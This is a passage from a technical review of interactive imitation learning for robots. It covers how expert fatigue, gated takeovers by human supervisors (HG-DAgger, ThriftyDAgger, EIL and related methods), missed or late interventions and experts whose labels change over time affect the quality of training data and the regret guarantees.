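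In the first experiment, participants' pedal responses became steadily slower, but they caught the same share of letters throughout. They got better and then worse at holding back at an X when letters came one or four seconds apart, but did not change at two seconds. Their steering accuracy around correct pedal presses kept improving at the fastest pace, but improved and then worsened at the slower paces. Participants therefore seemed to be learning by some of Rann and Almor's measures and tiring by others.

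Improvement with practice requires the opposite correction from fatigue. If the expert is still learning to use the controls, the first labels are less reliable, so giving early answers more weight makes the data worse.

Boredom looks like fatigue, but the remedy may be more work. Some theories attribute the vigilance decrement to overload, which uses up a person's mental resources, and others to monotony, which lets the mind wander. Hemmerich and colleagues cite evidence for both, including an experiment in which performance declined under low and high mental load but not under moderate load. A later attempt did not reproduce this result. If monotony is the problem, a learner that asks fewer and easier questions may get worse answers.

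The time of day also matters, because alertness follows a daily rhythm that differs from person to person. If everyone works from nine to five, a developer can't tell the effect of the hour from the effect of the workload. Starting some sessions in the morning and others in the afternoon would separate the two. Repeating a few questions after a break would distinguish fatigue from a lasting change in how the expert wants the robot to behave, since rest should reverse only the fatigue.

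### Breaks, session length and fresher experts

Breaks could make the vote much more accurate in the voting example. If a rest after every ten questions brought the noise back to 10%, an equal vote of all forty answers would be wrong about once in 10 billion times instead of 87 times in 10,000. Real errors are not independent enough for the vote to be that accurate, but breaks would still improve it.

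The evidence on how fully people recover is less precise. Hemmerich and colleagues report that breaks restore vigilance at least partly, and that people do better when they control the pace. Rewards helped only briefly.

Mou and colleagues also describe an analysis by Vosshenrich and colleagues (2021) of 117,402 reports by trainee radiologists. It compared the trainee's first version of each report with the final version after staff review. The similarity between the two versions fell over each working day but partly recovered around midday, and this recovery shrank towards the end of the week. This suggests that lunch breaks helped and that some fatigue carried over from day to day, although the mix of cases may also vary with the hour.

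None of these results gives a safe session length for teaching a robot. The twenty laps in the kart experiment of Ross and colleagues amount to about 67 minutes of steering at five labels a second. The performance of Mackworth's observers had declined well before that, but they were waiting for rare signals, while a driver is constantly busy. Very short sessions also have a drawback if the expert needs a few minutes to warm up after each break.

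When several experts are available, the learner can ask whoever is least tired. *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning* (Mortágua, 2025) tested a system that ranks annotators by past accuracy, mood and fatigue before assigning each question. The annotators were simulated, with fatigue set to worsen their performance by 2% or 4%. Using mood and fatigue reduced the number of wrong labels, but improved the trained model's accuracy by less. The experiment estimates the benefit of knowing how tired annotators are, but a real system would first have to measure or estimate their fatigue.

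### How much of the case comes from other tasks

None of these studies had people teach a robot. The closest were Somon and colleagues' study, in which participants judged a machine's decisions without correcting them, and Rann and Almor's, in which participants steered a cursor with no learner involved. The rest of the evidence comes from tasks involving clock hands, mammograms, photographs and tweets. The singulation study by Laskey and colleagues had people teach a robot in two-hour sessions, but it did not measure how much fatigue affected the labels.

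These other tasks make it plausible that a robot's teacher gets less accurate over time, but they provide little evidence about how fast or in which direction. Physical effort may matter more when someone moves a heavy robot arm by hand, while steering might keep people more alert than labelling a video does. A developer who wants to weight labels by fatigue has to measure it on the actual task.

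### Handing cases to a person who tires

Two methods from 2026 build fatigue into the decision to involve a person. Both belong to a field called learning to defer, in which a classifier labels some cases itself and hands the others to a human expert. To make the fewest errors on the current case, the system should hand it over whenever

P(expert is right, now) ≥ P(classifier's best guess is right).

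Fatigue changes this decision only if it lowers the expert's accuracy from above the classifier's to below it. If the classifier is 80% accurate, an expert whose accuracy falls from 99% to 95% is still the better choice.

Zhang and colleagues' method, FALCON, also looks ahead, because each case it hands over makes the expert less accurate on later ones. After a short warm-up, the expert's accuracy follows the curve

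w(n) = w_base + (w_peak − w_base)/(1 + exp(k(n − c))).

Here n is the number of cases the expert has already handled, c is the midpoint of the decline, and k sets how steep it is. In one of the paper's example settings, applied to a 200-case session, the expert's accuracy rises from 90% to 100% over the first 10 cases, then falls to 85% after 75 cases and about 72% after 100. Cases that the classifier handles do not tire the expert, so FALCON can use the expert's most accurate period for the images that need it. It learns when to hand over cases by reinforcement learning, within limits on the share it may hand over.

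Zhang and colleagues compared FALCON with four earlier methods on four image datasets, and FALCON had the highest overall score on each. The table shows its results on one dataset, Cifar100, after training on each pattern of fatigue. The score is the percentage accuracy averaged over every possible division of work between classifier and expert.

| Simulated fatigue | Best earlier method | FALCON |
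|---|---|---|
| Slight | 78.8 | 79.6 |
| Normal | 73.1 | 76.9 |
| Rapid | 67.4 | 72.4 |

FALCON's advantage grows from less than one point to five as fatigue gets worse, as one would expect if it gains by planning around fatigue. However, every expert was simulated, including in the test headed "Real-world Human Studies", where the expert follows the 1997 mammography curve while labeling images of colon tissue. The simulation also assumes that all images are equally tiring and equally likely to produce a mistake, and that the expert never recovers within a session.

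Mou and colleagues replace the fixed curve with a learned model, in two versions. One learns a separate rule for each position in the sequence of cases. The other uses a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from earlier cases, including whether the expert's most recent known answer was right. The network gets this feedback only for cases it has handed to the expert.

The simulated experts' accuracy followed the curves of three CIFAR-10H workers. The combined system was more accurate with the network than with standard learning to defer.

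| CIFAR-10H worker | Standard method | Network | Network without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 454 | 90.4% | 93.7% | 93.3% |
| 1004 | 91.5% | 93.7% | 93.6% |
| 54 | 93.9% | 94.8% | 94.8% |

Most of the improvement remained when the network received no feedback. It had learned when in the session each worker usually declined, and recent answers added little. Feedback helped more when the simulated expert departed from the usual pattern, but it still added at most about 0.6 points in the reported tests of a temporary drop for worker 454.

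Mou and colleagues also replayed the three workers' real answers, with gains of 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points. The last gain was too small to distinguish from chance. This is the only test in either paper with recorded human answers. It is easier than it sounds because the accuracy curves used in training came from the same 200 answers per worker, so the system did not have to predict when a worker's accuracy would drop in a new session.

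Mou and colleagues' chest X-ray test raises a doubt about how often fatigue matters in practice. They took the daily pattern from the trainee radiologists' reports and scaled it to the accuracy of real radiologists. The resulting changes in accuracy were too small to alter the decision to hand over a case, so the team exaggerated the changes until accuracy ranged from 50% to 100%. They describe the result as a stress test, not an estimate of how real radiologists perform. A third test, on hate speech, used invented accuracy curves.

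Neither method carries over directly to imitation learning. Both deal with classification, where a wrong answer to one case does not affect the next case. Both also train on cases with known right answers, whereas an imitation learner usually has only the expert's answers. Early in training, the learner cannot take over from a tired expert, because its policy is worse than the expert's.

The two papers also model different parts of the problem. In Zhang and colleagues' simulation, asking more questions makes the expert less accurate, but the system does not learn from the expert's mistakes as they happen. Mou and colleagues' network can react to mistakes, but their simulated expert gets worse at the same rate regardless of how many cases the system hands over. An interactive learner would need both parts. It would also have to keep asking a tired expert occasional questions because, as Mou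 and colleagues point out, a system that rarely asks cannot detect when the expert has recovered.

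## Deciding when to ask, and what silence means

Asking fewer questions reduces the expert's workload, and it is unavoidable when the expert is absent or busy. Methods that ask less often than DAgger add a gate, a rule that determines when the expert takes over. The gate saves the expert time but leaves most states unlabeled, so the method also needs a way to interpret the missing labels.

### Counting the supervisor's time

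Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, define supervisor burden as

B = L·C + D.

C is the expected number of times control changes hands in a run, in either direction. D is the expected number of actions the person performs, and L is the time one switch takes, measured in actions. A switch includes putting down other work, taking the controls and working out what the robot is doing. Taking over ten times for two actions each takes as long as 20L + 20 actions. Taking over twice for ten actions each takes as long as 4L + 20. If L is 5, the totals are 120 and 40, although the person supplies 20 labels either way.

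The formula counts nothing for watching, which occupies a human-gated supervisor for the whole run, however low B is.

### When the person decides

The standard human-gated method is HG-DAgger, by Kelly and colleagues. When the person judges that the policy has entered an unsafe state, they take over, steer back to a safe one and return control. Each new policy learns from the initial demonstrations and all the takeovers so far, but not from what the policy did by itself.

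The policy is an ensemble of neural networks, and the spread of their outputs measures its "doubt". The computer records the doubt at the start of each takeover, and the average of the last quarter of these values becomes a threshold. The threshold is used to identify where the finished policy is trustworthy, not to train it. In a driving simulation, the policy had 12 times as many collisions per metre when it started in states above the threshold as when it started in states below it.

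The task was to weave between parked cars on a two-lane road. In a test with a real car and simulated obstacles, the HG-DAgger policy never collided or left the road. The DAgger policy collided once and left the road once, while the cloned policy collided once and left the road six times. Kelly and colleagues warn that the test was too short for firm conclusions.

### When the robot decides

SafeDAgger, an early robot-gated method, trains a classifier to predict whether the policy's next action would differ from the person's by more than a set threshold. The person takes over when the classifier predicts that it would, and the robot regains control as soon as the prediction changes. When the prediction hovers around the threshold, control can switch between them every few steps.

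LazyDAgger uses two thresholds, like a thermostat that turns the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 21. The robot requests help when the predicted difference between its action and the person's exceeds the upper threshold. Once the person is in control, the robot can measure this difference directly instead of predicting it, and it takes back control when the difference falls below the lower threshold.

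Hoque and colleagues tested both rules on a robot that had to smooth, align and fold a cloth, with a human supervisor and a policy that was no longer learning. Over ten trials, SafeDAgger's rule led to 53 switches, 34 human actions and two successes. LazyDAgger's led to 21 switches, 43 human actions and eight successes, so it burdens the supervisor less if a switch takes more than 0.28 times as long as an action. In both of LazyDAgger's failures, the robot did not ask for help even though its action was far from the supervisor's.

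A difference in actions is also a poor measure of danger. A gripper moving through open space can be far from the person's path without harm, while the same error at the moment of grasping ruins the task. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) therefore uses two other tests.

- Novelty is the disagreement among five networks trained on different resamplings of the person's data. It is high in states unlike those the person has shown.
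- Risk is 1 minus the estimated chance that the policy will complete the task from the current state. It can be high in a familiar state, for example when a ring is wedged against the peg it should slide over.

The robot asks for help if either value is above its threshold. It takes control back when its action is close to the person's and the risk is below the median for the states it has visited.

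The person sets a budget, such as requests in 1% of steps. The method then sets separate thresholds for novelty and risk, each at the level that 1% of previously visited states exceed. In one task, novelty triggered requests at a rate of 1.15% and risk at 0.79%, so together they came to nearly twice the budget. Hoque and colleagues suggest lowering the budget at night, when fewer operators are available.

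This kind of budget controls how often the robot asks, which may have little to do with how often it needs help. A policy that needs help in a tenth of its states has roughly the same quota as one that needs it in a hundredth. Gao and colleagues point out that the method also depends on the accuracy of both estimates.

Another approach is to learn from people when to ask. AIM, the method in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025), trains a network to approximate a human's takeover decisions and requests help where it predicts the human would step in. It needed fewer interventions than earlier methods, but the paper includes no experiments with real people. If a person regularly overlooked one kind of mistake, the network would learn not to request help with it.

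### One person and three robots

Hoque and colleagues tested ThriftyDAgger with ten people aged 18 to 37, some with no experience of robotics. Each person supervised three simulated robots that had to pick up a ring and thread it over a peg. Everyone tried four methods in random order, for 350 time steps each. With the three robot-gated methods, participants played a card-matching game until a chime signalled that a robot needed help. If several robots needed help at once, they waited in a queue. With the fourth method, HG-DAgger, participants had no card game and watched all three robots, deciding for themselves when to step in.

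The table gives averages per participant.

| Method | Takeovers | Human actions | Tasks completed | Card pairs found | Seconds steering | Total seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 198 | 5.1 | none (no game) | 533 | 793 |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 234 | 3.0 | 17.7 | 448 | 613 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 220 | 5.1 | 20.9 | 415 | 610 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 179 | 9.2 | 33.0 | 365 | 626 |

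Participants also rated their mental demand and frustration from 1 to 5. Both were lower with ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger than with HG-DAgger and SafeDAgger. People found it cumbersome to keep track of three robots at once, and SafeDAgger's constant interruptions annoyed them.

HG-DAgger and ThriftyDAgger differ more in the attention they require than in steering time. Participants had to watch for all 793 seconds with HG-DAgger, but were needed for 365 seconds with ThriftyDAgger. Part of the 793 seconds came from the slower display of three robots at once.

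HG-DAgger also has a weakness when one person supervises several robots. Participants were steering one of three robots in 198 of the 350 steps (57%). The other two kept moving, and participants could only glance at them, so the lack of a takeover in those steps is very weak evidence that nothing was wrong with them.

Robot-gating also has a limit on how many robots one person can supervise. Three robots kept a ThriftyDAgger participant busy for 58% of the session, so about five would have taken up all of it, and with more than that the queue would keep growing.

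A robot may also need a person when it can do every step of a task but it isn't clear which should come next. *PATO* (Dass, Pertsch and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of vegetables that could go into the oven or onto a plate. Like ThriftyDAgger, its system asks for help when an ensemble's predictions of the next movement disagree. It also asks when its predictions of the next goal vary widely, and the operator can take over at any time. In user studies, the system reduced operators' mental load and let one person collect data with several simulated robots at once.

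### What gating does to the guarantee

With gating, the developer can measure the learner's error rate only where the person acted, not across all the visited states, as the DAgger theorem requires. If a share q of the states have labels, the true error rate is

qe + (1 − q)s,

where e is the error rate in the labelled states and s the error rate in the silent ones.

The running example has 100 steps and a recovery cost of 2. If the person acts in 10% of the states and the learner matches 99% of those labels, e is 0.01. But s could be anything from 0 to 1, so the bound on the extra cost could be as low as 0.2 or as high as 180. No run can cost more than 100, so without further assumptions the theorem guarantees nothing.

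The labelled states are also an unusual sample, because they lie around mistakes that the person noticed or the robot predicted. After the first step of a takeover, the person's actions determine which states come next, so the learner did not reach most of the labelled states by itself.

*Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) shows that a learner trained on takeovers alone can become nearly optimal at copying the person's recoveries, yet arbitrarily bad at avoiding the need for them. The paper's counterexample is like a junction where a car can turn right onto a safe road or left onto an icy one, where the person takes over and steers. The person never acts at the junction, so the data cover only driving on ice. A policy that always turns left and then steers perfectly on the ice has zero loss, the same as one that turns right.

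The original HG-DAgger would probably handle this junction because it keeps the initial demonstrations, which would show the person turning right. The problem remains when a policy starts to go wrong in a state that the demonstrations don't cover and the person doesn't intervene.

Robot-gating has the same gap for a different reason. If all five of ThriftyDAgger's networks agree on a wrong action and the risk estimate is low, the robot doesn't ask, so it gets no label there and retraining may not fix the error. RAVIOLI, the margin-based method of Sekhari and colleagues, also skips questions, but it keeps its guarantee by skipping only those for which all plausible models in its class give the same answer.

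### Reading silence as approval

Spencer and colleagues address this by using the silent steps as well. Their method, Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), assumes that the person considers some actions good enough, leaves the robot alone while it keeps to those, and takes over as soon as it does not. EIL sorts the steps of each run into three groups.

- Steps well before a takeover count as good enough.
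- The last steps before a takeover, 15 in their driving tests, count as bad.
- The person's steps during the takeover are actions to copy.

The learner scores every action in every state and takes the action with the lowest score. Training pushes the scores of good-enough actions below a fixed threshold and those of bad actions above it. It also gives the person's action a lower score than the alternatives. At the junction, the left turn gets a high score because it comes just before a takeover.

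With this extra loss, a no-regret guarantee also covers the states where the person stays silent. The guarantee is weaker than DAgger's, because the actions that count as "good enough" include some the person would not have chosen. It also depends entirely on the person stepping in at the right moment.

Spencer and colleagues tested EIL on a one-tenth-scale car that had to take a sharp right turn. They told their human expert to intervene as consistently as possible. HG-DAgger learned to avoid collisions from 223 steps of human control, fewer than EIL's 311. But its final policy weaved, with a jerkiness of 0.0217, compared with 0.0135 for EIL and 0.0114 for the human. HG-DAgger's data consisted largely of abrupt recoveries, and the steps it discarded contained much of the smooth driving.

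One simulation varied how readily the expert stepped in. An overeager expert supplied many labels but prevented the mistakes the learner needed to see, and an overly passive one taught it almost nothing. In another simulation, where the expert judged similar-looking states very differently, both EIL and HG-DAgger learned quickly at first and then stopped improving.

### When the person misses 30% of the mistakes

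Suppose that the robot needs help in a share p of its steps, and that the person overlooks a share m of these and never takes over without need. The chance that a silent step actually needed help is then

mp/(1 − p + mp).

For example, suppose 10 of the 100 steps in a run need help and the person misses 30% of them. The person acts in 7 steps and stays silent in 93, and 3 of those silent steps (3.2%) are false approvals. A perfectly attentive person would give none. If the learner then repeats those three wrong actions in every run, they can raise its cost by as much as 6.

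Repeated silence is stronger evidence that an action is correct than a single silence, if the expert misses mistakes at random. An expert who has a 30% chance of missing a mistake each time, independent of the other times, will stay silent three times in a row at the same mistake only 2.7% of the time. The table shows how much repetition strengthens the evidence.

| Steps that need help | Still needed help after one silence | After three silences |
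|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.6% | 0.06% |
| 10% | 3.2% | 0.3% |
| 30% | 11.4% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 23.1% | 2.6% |

Silence is least reliable early in training, when the policy needs help most often. Once the policy needs help in only 2% of steps, one silence is better evidence that it doesn't need help than three silences were when it needed help in 30% of steps.

As with labels, repetition doesn't remove systematic errors. Someone who cannot see the far side of the gripper will approve a bad grasp on that side every time. Misses also cluster in time, since a person who looks away misses everything that happens until they look back.

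HG-DAgger is less exposed to this problem than EIL because it infers nothing from silence. A missed intervention leaves HG-DAgger without a label but can give EIL a wrong one.

Misses also distort the most common measure of progress, the number of takeovers. If a policy needs help in 10% of steps throughout but the person's miss rate rises from 10% to 50%, takeovers fall from 9 to 5 per 100 steps, and the policy appears to have improved by almost half. Given the evidence that attention can decline over a session, a developer needs to test the policy separately before believing such a trend.

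### Late takeovers

A person who does notice a mistake still needs time to react. Suppose that in 1,000 steps the robot makes 20 mistakes, each of which lasts five steps if nobody intervenes, so that again 10% of steps need help. The person misses 6 mistakes, so 30 bad steps pass in silence, and takes over two steps late in the other 14, which adds 28 more. Of the 958 silent steps, 58 are bad, or 6.1%, almost twice the share from misses alone.

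If the delay were always the same, discarding the last two steps before every takeover would bring the share back to 3.2%. EIL goes further and marks the steps before a takeover as bad. With a window of 15 steps, it would mislabel 182 harmless steps in the example. Spencer and colleagues used a long window because their car planned 15 steps ahead and the cause of a problem usually came well before the takeover. They report that a badly chosen window makes EIL perform more like HG-DAgger.

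*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) finds that delays can substantially degrade the policy. The longer the delay, the more states lie between the mistake and the takeover, and the harder it is to tell which action caused the problem. The paper's method, LfDI, relies on people knowing afterwards roughly how late they were, and combines this with the time and place of each takeover. A driver who reacted slowly to an obvious skid could plausibly estimate the delay, but someone who didn't see the problem begin is less likely to be able to.

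The steps just after a takeover are also suspect. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026), a study with test drivers, notes that drivers react with a delay and that the recovery passes through undesirable states. EIL can optionally mark the first part of a takeover as undesirable while still copying the person's actions.

Late takeovers do little harm when a robot arm can wait next to an object. Kobayashi (2025) argues in *CubeDAgger* that they are dangerous when the robot has to keep its balance, because a sudden change of command can make it fall. CubeDAgger blends the person's action with those of several policies instead of switching between them. A four-legged robot trained this way learned in 30 minutes of interaction to scoop up balls with a net. However, the person has to supply actions continuously, which gives up the saving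 in labour that gating was meant to bring.

### Falling takeover rates in I3L

*I3L* (Ai, Luey and colleagues, 2026) introduces controls that make it easier for a person to take over from a robot. The controls are motorised copies of the robot's arms that follow its movements while it works alone, so they are already in the right position when the person grabs them. Touching a grip transfers control to the person, and letting go returns it to the robot.

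One study used HG-DAgger on eight tasks, such as hanging up a mug and making microwave popcorn, with four rounds of 25 runs each. The first policies succeeded in 25.6% of tests on average. Adding 100 full demonstrations raised this to 58.3%, while adding 100 runs with corrections raised it to 93.9%. Over the four rounds, the time humans spent in control per run fell by 72%. Inattentive supervisors cannot be the main reason for that fall, because the final policies succeeded without help.

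I3L also tests a learner that copies everything the robot did, including the steps in which nobody intervened. This is a cruder reading of silence than EIL's, because it treats the robot's own actions as labels, even those just before a takeover. In two simulated tasks, a person decided when to intervene and a planning program supplied the corrections. On a task with a fridge and a radio, copying everything led to 88.0% success after four rounds, compared with 90.0% for HG-DAgger, though copying everything was ahead in each of the first three rounds. On a task with strawberries, it led to 10.8%, compared with 92.8% for HG-DAgger. The two tasks used different kinds of policy, so the experiment does not show why copying everything did so much worse on only one of them.

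Three operators with different levels of experience each taught a robot arm to hang up a mug over three rounds of 25 runs. The table shows the share of time each operator had spent in control since training began.

| Operator | After round 1 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.1% | 11.8% |
| 2 | 34.6% | 19.9% |
| 3 | 16.4% | 14.7% |

These are running totals, so they understate the decline. If all rounds were equally long, the operators were in control for about 10%, 13% and 14% of the last two rounds. By then, the operator who had at first intervened twice as much as the others intervened about as much as they did.

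An operator can spend a small share of the time in control because the policy is good or because the operator is tolerant, and the study does not report how well each operator's final policy worked on its own. Ai and colleagues also acknowledge that they measured only the time spent in control, although the operators had to supervise throughout.

### An assistant expert

*Easy-IIL* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) hands most of the teaching to a program. The person demonstrates the task once. The program, called the assistant expert, finds the same objects in a new camera image, works out how they have moved and adapts the recorded path to fit. It then produces the remaining demonstrations and takes turns with the learner during training. The person watches and steps in only when the task is about to fail.

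Ten people tried the system on two simulated tasks, and five of them also tried it on two real ones. Average success was within 4% of that of three standard methods, including HG-DAgger, while the person's share of all recorded actions was nine to ten times lower. Participants also rated their workload from 0 to 100, where lower is better.

| Task | Best standard method | Easy-IIL |
|---|---|---|
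| Basketball in hoop (simulated) | 56.5 | 25.3 |
| Chicken in saucepan (simulated) | 70.3 | 33.4 |
| Hang up a cup (real) | 62.5 | 28.8 |
| Toy duck in cooker (real) | 81.7 | 38.3 |

Part of the relief comes from recording one initial demonstration instead of ten. The participants still had to watch, and their silence had a new consequence because Easy-IIL trains on the assistant's actions unless the person steps in. It never trains on the learner's own actions. In one run that Zhang and colleagues show, the assistant was about to grasp a cup at a skewed angle. If the person had missed this, the bad grasp would have entered the data as an expert's label.

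The assistant succeeded in 91.7% and 88.9% of attempts at the two simulated tasks. Policies trained on 80 runs reached 97.8% and 94.4%, so the learner can outperform its main teacher. The approach requires a task that a program can already perform fairly well after one demonstration.

### Whether less work produced better labels

Easy-IIL roughly halved people's workload without improving the trained policies. The program supplied most of the labels, so this result can't show whether people's own corrections got better. The three-robot study can't show this either, because it counted the tasks that the robots completed with a person's help and did not test policies trained on each participant's corrections.

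Hoque and colleagues tested trained policies in a single-robot experiment. After 10,000 steps of training on the ring task, ThriftyDAgger's policy succeeded in 73 of 100 attempts and HG-DAgger's in 57. ThriftyDAgger interrupted the person less often, 84 times compared with 124, but each interruption lasted much longer, so the person performed 4,153 actions for ThriftyDAgger and 1,705 for HG-DAgger. The higher success rate could be due to better labels or to having 2.4 times as many. On a block-stacking task, ThriftyDAgger again used more human actions, but its policy succeeded slightly less often, 52 times compared with 56 for HG-DAgger.

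Under the burden formula, ThriftyDAgger was less of a burden on the expert than HG-DAgger in the ring task only if handing control over and back took longer than about 61 actions. ThriftyDAgger compares much better if watching counts as work, because HG-DAgger needed someone to watch all 10,000 steps.

The best evidence of better labels comes from Kelly and colleagues' driving simulation, in which HG-DAgger and DAgger received nearly equal numbers of labels. HG-DAgger's policies improved faster and more steadily, while DAgger's became unstable in later rounds, when the person's steering had less effect on the car. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the perceived delay in the controls made the labels worse. The two methods also collected labels in different states, which could explain some of the gap. In this comparison, the person gained uninterrupted control rather than a lighter workload.

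## Experts who change during training

DAgger trains each new policy on the labels from every earlier round. This makes sense only if the expert would still give the same labels. Over days or weeks of teaching, an expert's labels can change for three reasons.

- Improvement: the person gets better at the task or at using the controls. Someone who has never moved a robot arm with a joystick gives clumsier labels in the first session than in the tenth.
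- A new goal: the person wants something different. Someone who used to like a fast ride may ask for a gentle one after the birth of a child.
- Influence: watching the learner changes what the person considers right. After hours in a car that stays close behind other cars, a passenger may come to accept the short gap as normal.

In all three cases, the person sincerely gives a new label for the same state. (Fatigue also changes labels, but rest reverses it, and people who exaggerate a correction on purpose have not changed their minds.)

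Which labels the learner should follow depends on why the expert changed, and the labels alone may not show the reason. An improving expert's early labels were mistakes even by the expert's own standards, but if the expert's goal changed, the early labels were right at the time. If the learner influenced the expert, the later labels are not obviously better.

### An expert who switches halfway

A simple example has one state and 100 rounds, with one label per round. Each label is how many metres to the right of the lane's centre the car should drive. The expert answers 0 for the first 50 rounds and 1 for the next 50, perhaps to leave more room for oncoming lorries. The loss is the squared difference between the learner's answer and the label. The learner starts at 0 and then, like DAgger, fits all the labels so far, which under this loss means answering with their average.

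The learner makes no errors in the first 50 rounds. In round 51 it still answers 0, and its loss is 1. The loss then falls slowly to 0.26 in round 100, for a total of 25.4. The best single answer in hindsight is 0.5, which has a loss of 0.25 in every round and 25 in total. The learner's average regret is therefore only about 0.004.

After round 100 the learner's answer is 0.5, only halfway to what the expert now wants, and reaching 0.9 would take another 400 rounds of consistent labels. The result is still excellent by the no-regret standard, but regret is low only because the benchmark, a single fixed answer, also does badly.

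The hindsight error of 0.25 is a warning sign, but an expert who tossed a coin between 0 and 1 would produce the same error. A developer can tell a changing expert from a random one by looking at the labels in order. Here, the labels are all below the fitted answer for 50 rounds and all above it afterwards.

### Forgetting old labels

The obvious remedy is to rely less on old labels. The learner can use a sliding window, which keeps only the most recent rounds, or discounting, which multiplies the weight of every old label by a factor below 1 each round. The table compares these methods in the switching example. Only the last column includes random error in each label, with a typical size of 0.5.

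| Method | Total loss after the switch | Answer after round 100 | Typical error from noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all labels | 25.4 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Keep the last 19 | 6.8 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| Discount by 10% per round | 5.2 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| Keep the last 5 | 2.2 | 1.00 | 0.22 |

A window of 19 labels and a 10% discount are equally sensitive to noise. Discounting adapts faster at first, but the window eventually drops the old answer completely. Both are far better than keeping every label if the expert switches, but keeping every label is best if the expert never changes. In that case, the learner that keeps five labels has more than four times the error.

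The right amount of forgetting depends on how fast the expert changes. If the answer moves by v each round and the random errors have a typical size of σ, a window of w labels lags behind by about vw/2, and noise adds an error of about σ/√w. The combined squared error is smallest at about

w = (2σ²/v²)^(1/3).

With σ = 0.5, this gives a window of 17 labels for a drift of 0.01 per round and 79 labels for a drift of 0.001. A developer rarely knows the drift rate v in advance, and the calculation does not work for sudden switches.

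Forgetting old labels causes another problem in DAgger, because the early rounds contain most of the states that a poor policy reaches, such as the edge of the kart track. Once the policy stops going to the edge, it collects no new labels there, and without the old ones it may start falling off again. Asking the expert to relabel stored states avoids this problem, because it updates the labels and keeps the same states in the data. Relabelling takes the expert's time, though, since ten rounds of 1,000 images need 10,000 new labels.

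When an expert adopts a new goal or improves with practice, later answers should get more weight than earlier ones. Fatigue calls for the opposite, so a developer who confuses it with either of these changes makes the data worse. Mou and colleagues handle fatigue by tracking how often the expert has recently been right, but this does not help with a new goal because their method assumes that the right answer stays the same.

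In *Accelerating Imitation Learning with Predictive Models*, Cheng, Yan and colleagues (2018) also give later rounds more weight, but to speed up training. For the same purpose, they predict how the loss will change in the next round. In favourable conditions, the gap to the best achievable result shrinks like 1/N² over N rounds, compared with (log N)/N for DAgger. If each round's weight is proportional to its number, the final answer in the switching example is 0.75 instead of 0.5. However, Cheng and colleagues justify the prediction on the grounds that the expert is the same in every round. When the expert switches, a prediction based on earlier rounds points towards the old answer.

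### Experts who settle down

In *On-Policy Robot Imitation Learning from a Converging Supervisor*, Balakrishna, Thananjeyan and colleagues (2019) analyse an expert whose labels change during training but converge. Their main example of a human expert is someone who starts out unfamiliar with the task or the controls.

They judge the learner by the labels that the final expert would have given in every round, although the learner only ever saw the labels the expert gave at the time. Let d_i be the average distance between these two sets of labels in the states of round i, and let δ be the largest distance between any two actions. For squared loss, they prove that

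regret against the final expert ≤ ordinary regret + 4δ Σ d_i.

The proof replaces one set of labels with the other, once in the learner's loss and once in the loss of the policy it is compared with. Moving a label by a distance d changes a squared loss by at most 2δd, so the two replacements give 4δd.

If the expert's labels settle, so that d_i shrinks to zero, the average of the extra term goes to zero too. For example, if δ is 1 and the distance in round i is 1/i, the extra term averages 0.21 per round over 100 rounds and 0.004 over 10,000. Any method with low ordinary regret, including DAgger under the usual conditions, then also has low average regret against the final expert.

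In the switching example, δ is 1 and each of the first 50 labels is a distance of 1 from the final answer. The extra term is therefore 4 × 50 = 200 over 100 rounds, or 2 per round. The bound is uninformative because no loss can exceed 1. The learner's actual regret against the final expert is about 75, which is still 0.75 per round.

If the expert never changes again, the extra term stays at a total of 200 however long training lasts, so after 10,000 rounds it averages only 0.02 per round. If the expert switches back and forth every 50 rounds, about half of the past labels always disagree with the latest ones, so the extra term stays near 2 per round and more training does not reduce it.

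A developer cannot check in advance which kind of expert they have. After round 50 in the example, the expert has given the same answer 50 times in a row and looks settled.

An expert's labels can also converge without improving. Balakrishna and colleagues say that their guarantees require only that the expert converge, although they also say they implicitly assume that the labels improve. If an expert settles into braking too late, the guarantees still hold, and the learner will brake too late as well.

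The experiments used a program called PETS as the expert. PETS learns how the robot responds to commands and uses that knowledge to plan actions. As the learner practised, PETS got better at predicting the robot's movements and so gave better labels. On two simulated arm tasks and on a real surgical robot, the learner closely followed PETS and chose actions 20 to 80 times faster. These results show that a learner can keep up with a teacher that steadily improves at a fixed goal. The experiments did not test human experts, who may improve in some situations, pick up bad habits in others and change goals.

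### Measuring the learner against a moving target

Dynamic regret exposes the problem in the switching example, because its benchmark is the best policy for each round instead of one fixed policy:

dynamic regret = Σ ℓ_i(π_i) − Σ min over π of ℓ_i(π).

In the example, the best answer in each round has a loss of zero, so the learner's dynamic regret is 25.4. Its average per round is 0.25, about 67 times the average ordinary regret.

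Lee, Laskey and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic Regret Convergence Analysis and an Adaptive Regularization Algorithm*, argue that dynamic regret is more informative than ordinary regret even if the expert never changes. A car with low ordinary regret may keep its lane well but avoid collisions badly, because ordinary regret averages its performance over many situations. Low dynamic regret means that, on average, hardly any policy in the class would have done better in the situations the car met.

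No algorithm can guarantee low dynamic regret in general. Lee and colleagues give the example of a target that jumps to a random number between −10 and 10 each round, so past rounds provide no information about the next one. The best constant guess, zero, has an average squared loss of 33, while the best answer for each round has no loss.

With a fixed expert, imitation learning is more predictable, because the loss changes only when the learner's own policy leads to different states. Lee and colleagues therefore assume continuity, meaning that a small change in the policy has only a small effect on the loss. Let β be the most that the gradient of the loss can change per unit of change in the policy that visits the states. Let α measure how strongly the loss curves upwards. If λ = β/α is below 1, the best policy for each round moves less than the learner's policy does, so the learner can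 catch up with it.

DAgger's average dynamic regret then goes to zero. It shrinks like 1/N if λ is below 0.5, and like N^(2λ−2) if λ is between 0.5 and 1. At λ = 0.9, cutting the regret to a tenth takes 100,000 times as many rounds. The condition may also fail where small differences have large consequences. On a cliff road, a slightly different steering angle can decide whether the car stays on the road or goes over the edge.

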